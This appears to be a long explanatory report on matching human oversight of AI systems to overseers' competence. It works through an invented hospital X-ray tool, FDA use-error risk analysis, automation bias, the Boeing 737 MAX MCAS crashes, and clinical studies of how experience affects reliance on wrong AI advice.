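# Matching human oversight of AI to the competence of the people who do it

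## What overseeing an AI system asks of a person

People who oversee an AI system watch what it does and step in when it is wrong or dangerous. A radiologist might check an AI tool's reading of a scan before the result reaches the ward, or an air traffic controller might reject a flight path that software has proposed. Lawmakers and companies treat this work as a main safeguard against harm from AI. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, as Langer, Dachselt and colleagues explain in *Challenges of Human Oversight*.

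People who oversee AI systems, here called overseers, range from leading specialists to staff with a day's training. A hypothetical hospital uses an AI tool that reports whether a chest X-ray shows a given finding. Consultant radiologists with years of experience reading X-rays oversee the tool during the day, while junior emergency doctors oversee it at night between patients. Both groups have the same tool, screen and written instructions.

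### What oversight is for

The most complete current definition of human oversight comes from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by twenty researchers from computing, psychology, law and neighbouring fields. They define it as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. "Deliberate" means that somebody has assigned the role and prepared the person for it, so a nurse who happens to notice an odd result is useful but is not overseeing in this sense. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe, however diligent the overseer is.

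Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the one before. The first is *handover*, in which the person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In the invented hospital, the tool goes offline and the doctor reads the X-ray unaided. Even this can be hard for a novice, because although the failure is obvious, taking over requires the skill that the tool was supplying.

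*Error detection* covers cases where the tool seems to be working but returns a wrong answer. Success depends on whether the error is detectable at all, whether this overseer can detect it, and whether the available intervention helps.

The most ambitious aim is *synergy*, where person and AI together do better than either would alone. The overseer has to reject wrong outputs and accept right ones, because someone who overrules a good tool too readily adds new errors. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) report in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that critics see little evidence that people can yet do this reliably. A hospital that aims for synergy therefore has a harder task than one that wants a competent fallback.

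Several people can share the oversight of an AI system. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the person who handles single cases in real time from those who study results over weeks and those who check compliance with rules and contracts. A doctor can correct one wrong report, but she is unlikely to notice from her own shifts that the tool has been getting worse over several months.

### Overseers and people who click "approve"

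An organisation can put a human into a process by adding an approval step. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that this alone does not make the person an overseer. They compare the approver to a gate, since the process cannot finish without her approval. An overseer is more like a switch, because the process runs by itself and the overseer can stop or redirect it. In the invented hospital, the doctor is a gate if no result enters the patient's record until she signs, and a switch if results go straight into the record and she can withdraw them.

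A person with hundreds of results to sign can approve them all without judging any, and the log will look the same as if she had weighed each one. An approval gate may therefore protect less than it seems to, even though a human touches every case. Her signature is not evidence that she meets the two conditions Baum and Laux set for an overseer: being systematically prepared to monitor the system, and being in a position to intervene so that the risk falls substantially.

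Often the person who works with an AI system also oversees it. A radiologist who uses the tool to write her own report is part of the process and may also be the only one watching it. Baum and Laux accept this combination, but note that while doing the work keeps her engaged and familiar with the cases, it may reduce the critical distance that oversight needs. Sterz and colleagues describe a sharper conflict in hiring, where a manager must correct unfair AI rankings, which may mean inviting candidates who look weaker on paper, while her main job is to invite only the strongest. Where nobody else can oversee the system, Baum and Laux recommend that someone further from the cases review the overall pattern, and that the system show where the person disagrees with independent benchmarks.

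### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues start from the aim of reducing risk and work out what a person needs to achieve it. They propose four conditions, all of which an overseer must meet to be effective.

An overseer needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and to know which action would help. This understanding, called epistemic access, does not have to be perfect. Gaube and colleagues break the monitoring part into three questions that are easier to check: whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly. In the invented hospital, a junior doctor's oversight could fail at any of these points. The ward monitor may be too coarse to show a faint shadow, she may look only at the area the tool has outlined, or she may mistake the shadow for part of a rib.

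She also needs causal power, meaning the power to change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or objections that the workplace disregards by default. Authority can also be limited in less obvious ways. If the invented hospital lets night doctors overrule the tool only after waking a consultant, they formally have the power but may seldom use it.

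Attention falls under what Sterz and colleagues call self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it through. Their example is a person watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. Lack of sleep has a similar effect, which matters for overseers on night shifts. Shortage of time affects more than one of the conditions. With a few seconds to respond, an overseer may not grasp what a warning means, and if the chance to override lasts a fraction of a second, she may understand the warning and still act too late.

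Finally, the overseer must want to reduce the risk. In the extreme case she acts from ill will, like a racist overseer of university admissions who overturns the high rankings of applicants of colour. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) also points to poor working conditions, which may reduce both motivation and attention, while *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that a satisfying job makes good intentions more likely. Even a measure meant to encourage care can backfire. Sterz and colleagues describe an overseer who must file a report after every override and lets a doubtful output stand because she is unsure she could justify herself.

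They reached these conditions by argument rather than experiment, so the list shows where to look for problems but not how much each condition matters. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much of it a given use requires. Competence is not on the list. It makes a person more likely to understand the situation, stay in control and use her powers well, but even a brilliant radiologist cannot oversee an AI system if she lacks authority over the result or access to the original images.

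### Knowing the task and knowing the system

The understanding an overseer needs comes from two sources. *Task expertise* is skill in the work the AI is doing, such as reading X-rays. *System knowledge* is knowing how the particular AI system being overseen behaves and where it fails.

A consultant radiologist on her first day with a new AI tool knows how to read scans but knows almost nothing about how the tool performs. In a worked example on head scans, Gaube and colleagues list conditions under which an AI tool may do badly, including patient movement, changes left by surgery, and scanners or patient populations that differ from those the developers used. Her experience will help her spot patient movement, but it won't help her predict which of these conditions make this tool perform worse, or by how much.

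The reverse occurs in their hiring example, where an AI system scores recorded job interviews. A technician monitoring the system's performance figures can see that scores have shifted for one group of applicants, but he is trained in technical benchmarks, not in judging whether an applicant suits the job.

Seniority is a poor guide to system knowledge. After six months of night shifts, a junior doctor in the invented hospital might know that the tool often misses the finding on images from the portable X-ray machine. A visiting consultant would not know this, despite being far better at reading the images. System knowledge also goes out of date, since a software update or a change in the mix of patients can alter where the tool fails.

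### Automation bias and use error

An overseer may have both kinds of knowledge and still not apply them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than the evidence warrants. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied it in pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, describe a mental shortcut in which people rely on the machine's cue instead of looking for information themselves. The shortcut is often reasonable. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational to attend to other work, and that a long run without bad consequences can then make people careless. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites resulting harms that range from false legal accusations to death.

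The bias leads to two types of error, and a spelling and grammar checker can produce both. A *commission error* is acting on wrong automated advice. CBS News described a study in which 33 undergraduates proofread a business letter, half of them with Microsoft Word's coloured underlining. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that some of those with the software changed correct phrases because it had flagged them. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a writer might type "He waved his right to an attorney" instead of "waived", see no underline and send the letter. The checker that the Los Angeles Times (2018) tried did not flag that sentence.

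A doctor using the hypothetical X-ray tool makes an error of commission if she treats a patient for a finding the tool wrongly reported, and an error of omission if she sends a sick patient home because the tool reported nothing. Errors of omission can be harder to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite research that finds causes of automation bias in the system's design and in the organisation as well as in the individual. Medical device regulators have long used a term that also allows for causes beyond the individual. A *use error* is an action, or a failure to act, by a user that leads to a different result from the one the designer intended or the user expected. For example, a cook might turn the wrong knob and heat an empty pan because the stove's four knobs are in a row but the rings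 they control are in a square. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), confines the term to errors that did or could cause harm and that device failure alone does not explain. It puts deliberate recklessness and sabotage in a separate category.

A person can make a use error without trusting a machine too much. Suppose the screen in the invented hospital shows "no finding". The tool checks for only one finding, but a tired doctor could take the words to mean that the whole chest is normal. She has misread the result, and different wording might have prevented the mistake.

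### Why experts alone are rarely enough

One remedy is to let only experts oversee AI systems, and in some fields this works. Gaube and colleagues describe air traffic control as a field where highly trained controllers can ignore the software's recommendations or disable a malfunctioning system, and where situations that make oversight infeasible are extremely rare. But aviation is among the most heavily regulated industries, and its staffing is hard for other fields to copy.

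The number of cases can also be an obstacle. In the hiring example, Gaube and colleagues list the risk that bad scores will go undetected because there are many applicants and little time to check them. Hours and cost are obstacles too. If the invented hospital's consultants cover ten hours of each day, covering all twenty-four would take 2.4 times as many consultant hours. A hospital can buy in night reading from radiologists elsewhere, but those providers may work with different AI systems, in which case the hospital gains task expertise but loses system knowledge.

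Some systems run where no expert could be present. Automated insulin pumps for type 1 diabetes adjust the dose day and night, often while the wearer sleeps. The overseers are patients, parents and school nurses. They can override a suggested dose or switch the automation off, though some of the parents and carers have no formal medical education. Clinicians routinely review the records about every three months. Other systems act too fast for anyone to intervene. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency braking, which is over before a human could correct it. A person can at most adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

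Even experts can be misled by the AI errors they are meant to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment in which experience reduced automation bias among radiologists but did not eliminate it. The supply of experts may also shrink. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who work with AI get less practice at the task, which can erode the skill they need to oversee it.

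An organisation whose overseers are not all experts can recruit and train for the missing skills, or it can change the *oversight design*, the arrangement of tasks, information, authority, time and tools through which an overseer works. Changing the design means adjusting what overseers see, decide and pass on until the people on shift can do the job. The AI Act's requirement for competent overseers favours the first approach, although the Act also requires developers to build systems that people can oversee effectively. Device regulation puts more weight on design. The FDA guidance calls on manufacturers to accommodate the variability and limitations of their users, and the FDA's web page on human factors lists less need for training among the benefits.

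Both approaches have limits. A day's course will not turn a junior doctor into a radiologist, and no screen layout by itself enables someone to judge a shadow she cannot interpret. The invented hospital has to decide whether to train its night doctors for an arrangement that suits the consultants or to give them a different job.

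## Describing the overseers and listing how they can fail

The invented hospital needs to know who its night doctors are and what mistakes they are likely to make before it can choose between giving them more training and giving them a different job. Makers of medical devices face the same problem, and their established method is to describe the people who will use the device, then go through its use task by task and write down how each task could go wrong. The FDA recommends both steps in its 2016 guidance. The guidance is not specific to AI, but it carries over easily because an overseer is a user of the AI system. It is also non-binding and written for manufacturers, but a hospital can apply the same method to a tool it has bought.

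### Profiling the people on the rota

An overseer profile briefly describes the people who will do the job. It covers their task expertise, system knowledge, training, workload, time for each case and authority. The FDA's list of user characteristics is longer and includes eyesight and motivation. It lists knowledge of similar devices separately from experience with the particular device, because people expect a new device to behave like the ones they know. For example, a doctor who has used another hospital's X-ray tool may assume that a new one fails in the same ways.

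The profile should describe practice, which often differs from policy. The hospital may promise every doctor a training session, but a third of the night staff may have joined since the last one. The FDA suggests contextual inquiry, which means watching people use a similar device in its real setting and asking them why they used it as they did. It also suggests interviews, and notes that some people will discuss things alone that they would not discuss in a group. A junior doctor who rarely opens the full-size image at four in the morning is more likely to admit it in private than in front of the consultant who writes her reference.

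The profile also needs an entry for the least prepared person likely to be on duty. The average overseer is a poor guide because oversight has to work even when the regular doctor is ill and a stranger is covering. The FDA similarly tells manufacturers to consider use by "unintended but foreseeable" users. In a hospital, such a user could be a locum (a temporary doctor from outside) or a nurse who reads the result before the doctor arrives.

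In the invented hospital, the tool displays "finding" or "no finding" beside each chest X-ray and outlines any finding on the image. The doctor on duty confirms or changes the result, and treatment follows what she enters. The hospital's profile might look like this, with every entry invented:

| | Consultant radiologists, day | Junior emergency doctors, night |
|---|---|---|
| Task expertise | Many years of reading X-rays all day | A few X-rays each shift, no specialist training |
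| System knowledge | Little experience of the tool on portable X-rays, which mostly come at night | None on arrival; after six months, aware that the tool often misses the finding on portable X-rays |
| Training on the tool | Half a day, a year ago | A 20-minute online module |
| Workload | About 100 X-rays in ten hours | About 15 X-rays a night, between patients |
| Time per case | About four minutes | Under a minute, with interruptions |
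| Authority | Can overrule the tool | Can overrule the tool on paper; in practice phones the on-call consultant first |
| Screen and surroundings | Diagnostic monitor in a dark, quiet room | Ward monitor in a bright, noisy one |
| Least prepared person likely | Visiting consultant, first day with the tool | Locum, first night, no training on the tool |

The consultants are worse placed in two respects. They know less about how the tool handles portable X-rays, and they see several times as many results, so they are more exposed to the long runs of correct answers that make people careless.

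### When overseers count as separate groups

The FDA treats two sets of users as distinct populations if their characteristics would probably affect how they interact with a medical device, or if they would perform different tasks on it. A difference in knowledge, experience or expertise is enough when it could lead to different use errors. Professional healthcare providers and lay users always count as separate groups, and so do adults and children. A manufacturer has to recruit separate test participants from each group.

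Under this rule, the people who oversee a child's insulin pump fall into at least two groups, because the school nurse is a professional and the parents are not. The hospital's doctors are all professionals, so the automatic division does not separate them, but the general test does. A consultant might miss a shadow because she did not look for it, while a junior doctor might see it and not know what it is. Since they are likely to make different errors, the hospital should analyse them separately.

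Overseers could be divided into ever smaller groups. The FDA accepts that people differ in unlimited ways and tells manufacturers to concentrate on the differences that matter most for using a medical device, such as age, education, impairments or occupational specialty. Two overseers can reasonably share a description if they would fail at the same tasks for the same reasons. Consultants working on Monday and Thursday would, so one description covers both, but a locum on her first night may need her own.

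The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for makers of devices that use AI, defines users broadly. They include everyone who interprets the output, the technicians who install the device and the administrators who help decide how to deploy it. An administrator may never see an X-ray but can still change the conditions overseers work under. For example, some tools let a hospital set the threshold at which they report a finding. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases missed findings, and a night doctor who does not hear of the change will rely on outdated knowledge of the system. The FDA wants the labelling of such devices to explain how users can tell which setting is in use.

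Under the draft, manufacturers should also describe the intended users and, where relevant, the qualifications of those who will interpret the output. A hospital can compare that description with its own profile. If the manufacturer designed and tested the X-ray tool for radiologists, the test results are not evidence that emergency doctors can oversee it at night.

### Breaking oversight into tasks

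With the profile done, the hospital can begin the *use-related risk analysis*, a table that lists each user task, how it can go wrong, the harm that follows and the control meant to prevent it. The tasks come from a task analysis, which breaks the use of a device into small steps. For example, the FDA's 2016 guidance divides the use of a hand-held blood glucose meter into seven tasks: insert the test strip, prick a finger, apply the blood, wait, read the number, interpret it and decide what to do. For each task, the analyst also works out what might cause an error and how to make the error rarer or the harm smaller.

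To find possible errors, the FDA separates each task into perception (noticing the information), cognition (making sense of it) and action (responding to it). For example, a patient whose blood sugar has fallen dangerously low might misread the number on the display in dim light, or read it correctly without realising that it is dangerous. She might also understand it but be unable to open a packet of glucose tablets because her hands are shaking. A bigger display would help only with the misreading.

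Most of the meter's tasks are physical, and an observer can see whether the patient does them properly. In the X-ray example, nearly all the work is reading, interpreting and deciding. An observer who sees a doctor confirm a result cannot tell whether she compared it with the image. In its 2025 draft, the FDA therefore tells manufacturers to assess "knowledge tasks" as well as physical ones.

A *critical task* is one that could cause serious harm if a user does it wrongly or not at all, where harm includes worse medical care. Engineers usually define risk as the likelihood and severity of harm combined. For use errors, the FDA gives more weight to severity, because likelihood is very difficult to determine and nobody may think of some errors until they watch people use the device. A task therefore stays critical even if the analysts believe hardly anyone would get it wrong.

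To list possible failures, analysts can use *failure mode and effects analysis*, which starts from a task and traces the consequences of an error, or *fault tree analysis*, which starts from a harm and traces its possible causes. For example, if a patient with the finding goes home untreated, perhaps the tool missed the finding and the doctor agreed, or the tool reported it and the doctor overruled the tool. Or perhaps the doctor corrected the tool's mistake after the ward had acted on the first result. An analyst who started from the doctor's screen could easily overlook that last possibility.

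Analysts can also leave out a whole task. *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory* (Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather, 2025) describes a study in which Google Health observed Thai clinics using an AI tool to detect diabetic eye disease. The tool rejected many photographs for poor quality, including some that human readers could have screened. Staff had more work and stress, and patients waited longer. A task analysis that began with reading the tool's result would have missed these problems, because they arose earlier, when staff were trying to get the tool to accept an image.

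The FDA recommends a mixed team for this work, which might include an experienced user or clinician, a design engineer and a specialist in human factors, the study of how people use technology. The hospital should add a junior doctor, since a consultant may have forgotten which mistakes beginners make. Even a good team will miss things. The FDA observes that use errors often surprise analysts, so it uses the finished table to guide testing, not replace it.

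### Choosing a control for each failure

Once the team has listed the errors, it has to decide what to do about them. The 2016 guidance takes its order of preference from the international standard for risk management of medical devices:

1. Change the design so that the error cannot happen or becomes less likely. A manufacturer can shape a connector so that it does not fit the wrong socket, or remove a button that people press by mistake.
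2. Add protection, such as a guard, an alarm or a lock that stops the user from going on until a condition is met.
3. Inform or train the user, for example with a warning in the manual.

Information and training come last because they depend on users, who may not have the manual to hand and who forget some of their training over time. The FDA says that a hazard may need several measures because one is often only partly effective. It also says that manufacturers should update instructions and training unless a design change removes the error completely, and should test that each control works and creates no new hazard.

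One of the FDA's examples of safer design, automating a function that people often get wrong by hand, needs particular care when the device uses AI. Automation can remove the manual error, but someone then has to notice when the automation is wrong. If the invented hospital responds to junior doctors' misreadings by having an AI tool read the X-rays first, it replaces the table's entry for misreading an X-ray with one for failing to notice the tool's errors.

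According to the FDA's 2025 draft, telling users about a significant clinical risk may not be enough to control it. The same draft includes a warning about explanations, such as a coloured overlay that marks the part of an image that influenced the model. These can help, but they can seriously mislead people if the manufacturer has not designed them well and tested them on the intended users. An explanation that reassures a consultant may therefore mislead a junior doctor.

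### Automation bias as a foreseeable use error

A hospital might mistakenly leave automation bias out of its risk table because the instructions tell doctors to check every image. A doctor who simply accepts a wrong result would then seem solely to blame.

The definitions in the FDA's 2016 guidance, however, suggest that relying too much on a usually accurate tool creates a use-related hazard. The guidance's list of situations that create such hazards includes inappropriate habits that the manufacturer anticipated and could have reduced but did not. Overreliance is such a habit. Researchers have found it in pilots and radiologists, so developers and hospitals can expect it in their own users. The case still counts when the tool itself makes a mistake, because the harm also depends on a person not catching it.

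Careless behaviour can count as a use error. The FDA has a separate category for recklessness and sabotage, called abnormal use, but it covers only conduct that the manufacturer could not reasonably control through design. Suppose a doctor confirms forty results in a row without opening any of the images. If the software could have required her to open each image first, the hospital should list the behaviour as a use error. Listing it this way does not excuse her, because the hospital can still judge her conduct separately.

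How a hospital classifies an error affects which remedies it looks for. If it blames the doctor, it will probably send her a reminder to be careful, which is the weakest form of control, but if it lists the error in its table, it has to consider changing her screen or workload first.

Henry and Forton (2026), of the consultancy Emergo by UL, reach a similar conclusion in *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*. They read the FDA's 2025 draft as calling for manufacturers to analyse over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias. Under-reliance belongs on the list because an overseer who rejects correct results also harms patients. Henry and Forton suggest that manufacturers could show how confident the AI is and require users to check its work when confidence is low. This control would help when the AI is wrong and its confidence is low, but it would do little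 about mistakes made with high confidence, and it might make users less careful with those.

Most existing rules offer little help with describing overseers and how they can fail. Wekenborg and colleagues point out that the principles behind these rules mostly predate medical AI, and argue that tools which influence clinical decisions need their own standards. They also criticise the focus on laboratory conditions, where overseers do not face the time pressure and distractions of a real ward. A row about automation bias should therefore describe the doctor at the end of a busy shift.

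### What makes an AI result easy to misread

Users can go wrong by trusting a tool too much or by misunderstanding what it reports. The FDA's 2025 draft traces such misunderstanding to the difficulty of following how some AI models reach their results. A person can follow a simple decision tree branch by branch, but even complete information about a large neural network's inputs and internal weights may not let anyone fully understand its recommendation. Users may therefore be unable to check for themselves whether the recommendation is appropriate.

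The FDA lists four circumstances that make the difficulty worse:

- The user has little training in interpreting the output of models.
- The situation calls for urgent action.
- The model has no evident biological mechanism, as when software predicts a disease from patterns that no doctor would recognise as a sign of it.
- The model changes through repeated updates.

The hospital's night doctors meet the first two conditions on most shifts, and any software update could add the fourth. The consultants are also at risk, because someone can read X-rays for years without learning how to interpret a model's output.

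A fictional device in the draft illustrates how much a user may need to know. The device analyses a heart tracing and reports either that "Disease X" is present, with advice to seek further evaluation, or that the disease is unlikely. It detects 87% of the patients who have the disease and correctly clears 83% of those who do not. In the FDA's example, 20% of the patients have the disease, and only 56% of the positive results are correct. In a clinic where 2% of patients had it, only about 9% of the positive results would be correct, because false alarms from healthy patients would far outnumber the true cases. The device would display the same words in both settings, so to interpret them the user has to know roughly how common the disease is among her own patients.

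The FDA may still change this text. It made finalising the guidance one of its top priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

### A risk table for the X-ray tool

The invented hospital's completed table below lists five tasks. The failures are informed guesses, and the last column gives the first control the hospital might try.

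| Task | Consultant's likely failure | Junior doctor's likely failure | Possible harm | Control to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice whether the tool has read the image | Overlooks a small "not processed" mark in a long list | Takes a blank result to mean "no finding" | The patient goes home with the image unread | Show "NOT READ" in place of the result and block confirmation |
| Understand what the result covers | Knows that the tool checks for one finding, but hurries past the rest of the image | Takes "no finding" to mean a normal chest | Another illness goes untreated | Name the finding in the result and state that the tool checked for nothing else |
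| Compare the result with the image | Glances only at the outlined area after many correct results | Looks, but cannot tell a faint shadow from a rib | A wrong result stands | Consultant: require her to open the full image. Junior doctor: send difficult images to someone who can read them |
| Confirm, change or escalate the result | Rejects a correct result because it contradicts her first impression | Confirms a result she doubts, to avoid waking the consultant | The patient gets the wrong treatment or none | Add a "not sure" button that passes the case on without a phone call |
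| Make sure the ward acts on a correction | Corrects the result after the ward has already read it | Tells a nurse but forgets to enter the change | Staff treat the patient on the basis of the wrong result | Alert the treating doctor whenever a result changes |

All five tasks are critical if missing the finding could seriously harm a patient. The third row shows why the hospital needs two columns for its doctors. Both may accept the same wrong result, the consultant because of not using the skill they have and the junior doctor because she doesn't have enough skill, even when she uses all of it. Requiring both to open the full image addresses the consultant's problem but does almost nothing for the junior doctor's.

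The fourth row depends on a profile that records practice as well as policy. Under the official rule, both doctors can overrule the tool, so an analyst who recorded only that rule would not have found the junior doctor's error.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

A risk analysis can look complete and still rest on a wrong description of the people involved. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-documented case. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS was conventional automation rather than AI, but the pilots had an overseer's job, which was to notice if it acted wrongly and stop it.

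MCAS activated in manual flight, with the wing flaps retracted, when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could interrupt it with switches on the control wheel, but it started again after five seconds if the sensor still showed too steep an angle.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, later reviewed how Boeing had assessed the danger of MCAS acting when it should not. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, Boeing made four assumptions about pilots:

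- They would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Boeing relied on pilots responding promptly and so classified the hazard as "major", a category that covers reduced control or a heavier workload for the crew and is less severe than "hazardous" and "catastrophic". That rating determined how strict the system's safety requirements had to be.

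Boeing put pilots in a simulator, but the simulator reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser, without the fault that might cause it. A faulty angle sensor would also set off other warnings, which these pilots did not get.

The crews who met the real fault had to deal with several problems at once. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the aircraft took off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a possible stall. The airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots countered it and MCAS pushed again, a cycle that repeated more than twenty times in six minutes. They did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

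A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. The captain cut off electric power to the stabiliser, switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut the power again. The crew worked through three checklists and adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered an expanded emergency procedure in the flight manual, with the signs of the fault and an instruction to cut off the power and leave it off for the rest of the flight. This was information for the user, the least preferred kind in the order of controls above. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 met a similar fault. They discussed the cut-off switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft still tended to dive, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. The data suggest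 that the power was back on about half a minute before the end of the flight. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Their difficulty was largely cognitive. The pilots almost certainly perceived the warnings, but they had to work out which of several problems to deal with first. The NTSB cited research showing that competing alerts can exceed people's mental capacity and narrow their attention, which delays the right response. It concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for this.

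Boeing's analysts judged the hazard to be moderate partly because they expected the overseer to deal with it, and they tested that expectation without the distractions of a real failure. An analyst filling in the X-ray table could easily make the same mistake by rating a missed finding as minor because "the doctor will catch it". It is safer to rate the harm as if the doctor misses the error, and to rely on her to catch it only after a realistic test shows that she does. The description of each failure should also include what else is likely to happen at the same time. For example, a network fault that disrupts the AI tool may also slow the image viewer and set every phone in the department ringing.

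The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, considering every alert that could accompany a failure, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It wanted other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners, and the FAA to alert foreign regulators to the problem. It also asked the FAA to seek better methods of checking assumptions about pilots and require their use, and to have standards set for cockpit systems that help crews identify the most urgent action, then require those systems.

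Regulators have since acted on both the machine and the assumptions about its users. The safety issues in the FAA's (2022) summary of the 737 MAX review include MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands, and the crew's recognition and response. US law now bars the FAA from certifying a new airliner design if the manufacturer applied on or after 27 December 2020 and the design lacks a crew alerting system with certain functions (FAA, 2025). Manufacturers must also disclose more about systems like MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *FAA toughens aircraft certification years after deadly Boeing Max crashes*.

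Progress on predicting what pilots will do has been more tentative. FlightGlobal reported that the European Union's aviation regulator acknowledged in a proposal that crews may not behave as manufacturers assume, and that this can invalidate a safety assessment. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), an industry body, reviewed the recommendations that followed the crashes and then published *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), which gives a method for anticipating crew errors and includes a sample worksheet.

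The choice of pilots has also changed. In 2019, HeraldNet's *Safety board* reported a suggestion that tests include ordinary airline pilots as well as highly experienced test pilots. A law signed in December 2020 applied the idea to the boards that evaluate pilot training for new aircraft. Aviation Week's *New FAA Policy Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* reports that these boards must now include airline pilots "of varying levels of experience", and Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* adds that the pilots must come from both American and foreign airlines. The hospital could likewise go through its risk table with both its consultants and a junior doctor in her first week.

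## How expertise changes reliance on wrong AI advice

The invented hospital's risk table lists unused skill as the cause of the consultants' errors and missing skill as the cause of the junior doctors'. Researchers have tested parts of that prediction by giving people with different amounts of experience the same AI advice, some of it wrong, and recording what each person decides.

The two figures that matter in such experiments are the *catch rate*, which is the share of the AI's errors that the overseer detects, and the *false override rate*, which is the share of the AI's correct outputs that she rejects. An overseer who ignores the AI completely may have a high catch rate, but she also rejects correct advice whenever her own judgement is wrong.

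### Radiologists and a pretend AI

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast) on a standard reporting scale. A system that the researchers presented as AI suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

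When the suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, they rated 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5% correctly, respectively.

A hospital that tested a tool only on cases the tool gets right would find the three groups of radiologists equally accurate. When the tool's suggestions were wrong, moderately experienced radiologists were more accurate than the least experienced by five percentage points, and very experienced radiologists were more accurate by another 21. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

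The figures compare two sets of mammograms, so they do not show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 without advice. If those 12 were harder than the rest, the AI did not cause all of the fall.

### Students, trainees and specialists

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 compare levels of experience in other clinical work. Three of them also recorded what people thought before they saw the advice, which helps separate the effect of the AI from the difficulty of the case.

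Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed photographs of 21 eardrums to 259 medical students and primary care doctors in Sweden. Participants had 30 seconds to decide whether each eardrum was normal, acutely infected or had fluid behind it. Straight afterwards they saw the same photographs in a new order, with diagnoses that one of the researchers had made up and presented as the AI's. These diagnoses were right for 18 photographs and wrong for three.

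On those three, the wrong advice lowered the students' accuracy from 35% to 17%, well below the roughly 33% expected from guessing randomly among three diagnoses. Accuracy among doctors with at least 11 years of clinical experience fell from 56% to 36%.

The most experienced doctors in a study by Hedman and colleagues resisted wrong AI advice somewhat better than students did, but it still misled them often. For each group, the researchers divided the number of correct answers that people abandoned after wrong advice by the number they kept. The ratio was 0.9 for these doctors and 1.4 for students, which means that the doctors gave up about 47% of their correct answers and the students about 58%. The doctors also had the largest fall of any group, at 20 points. Hedman and colleagues nevertheless write that the most experienced doctors "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions". Their conclusion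 seems to rest on the ratio, because they count only values above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people.

Qualified radiographers, who take X-rays and in some hospitals also report on them, did better in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025). The study tested 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers with a real AI system that had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations of arms and hands. Each participant judged three examinations, first alone, then with a heatmap of the areas the AI had relied on, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its stated confidence.

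When the AI was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59% to 49% and the radiographers' from 69% to 64%. When it was right, the students gained 13 points and the radiographers 15. The students said the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds in 33% of responses, compared with 19% for the radiographers. A hospital would want an overseer to respond as the radiographers did. The difference in how often the groups changed their minds was statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy between the groups were not.

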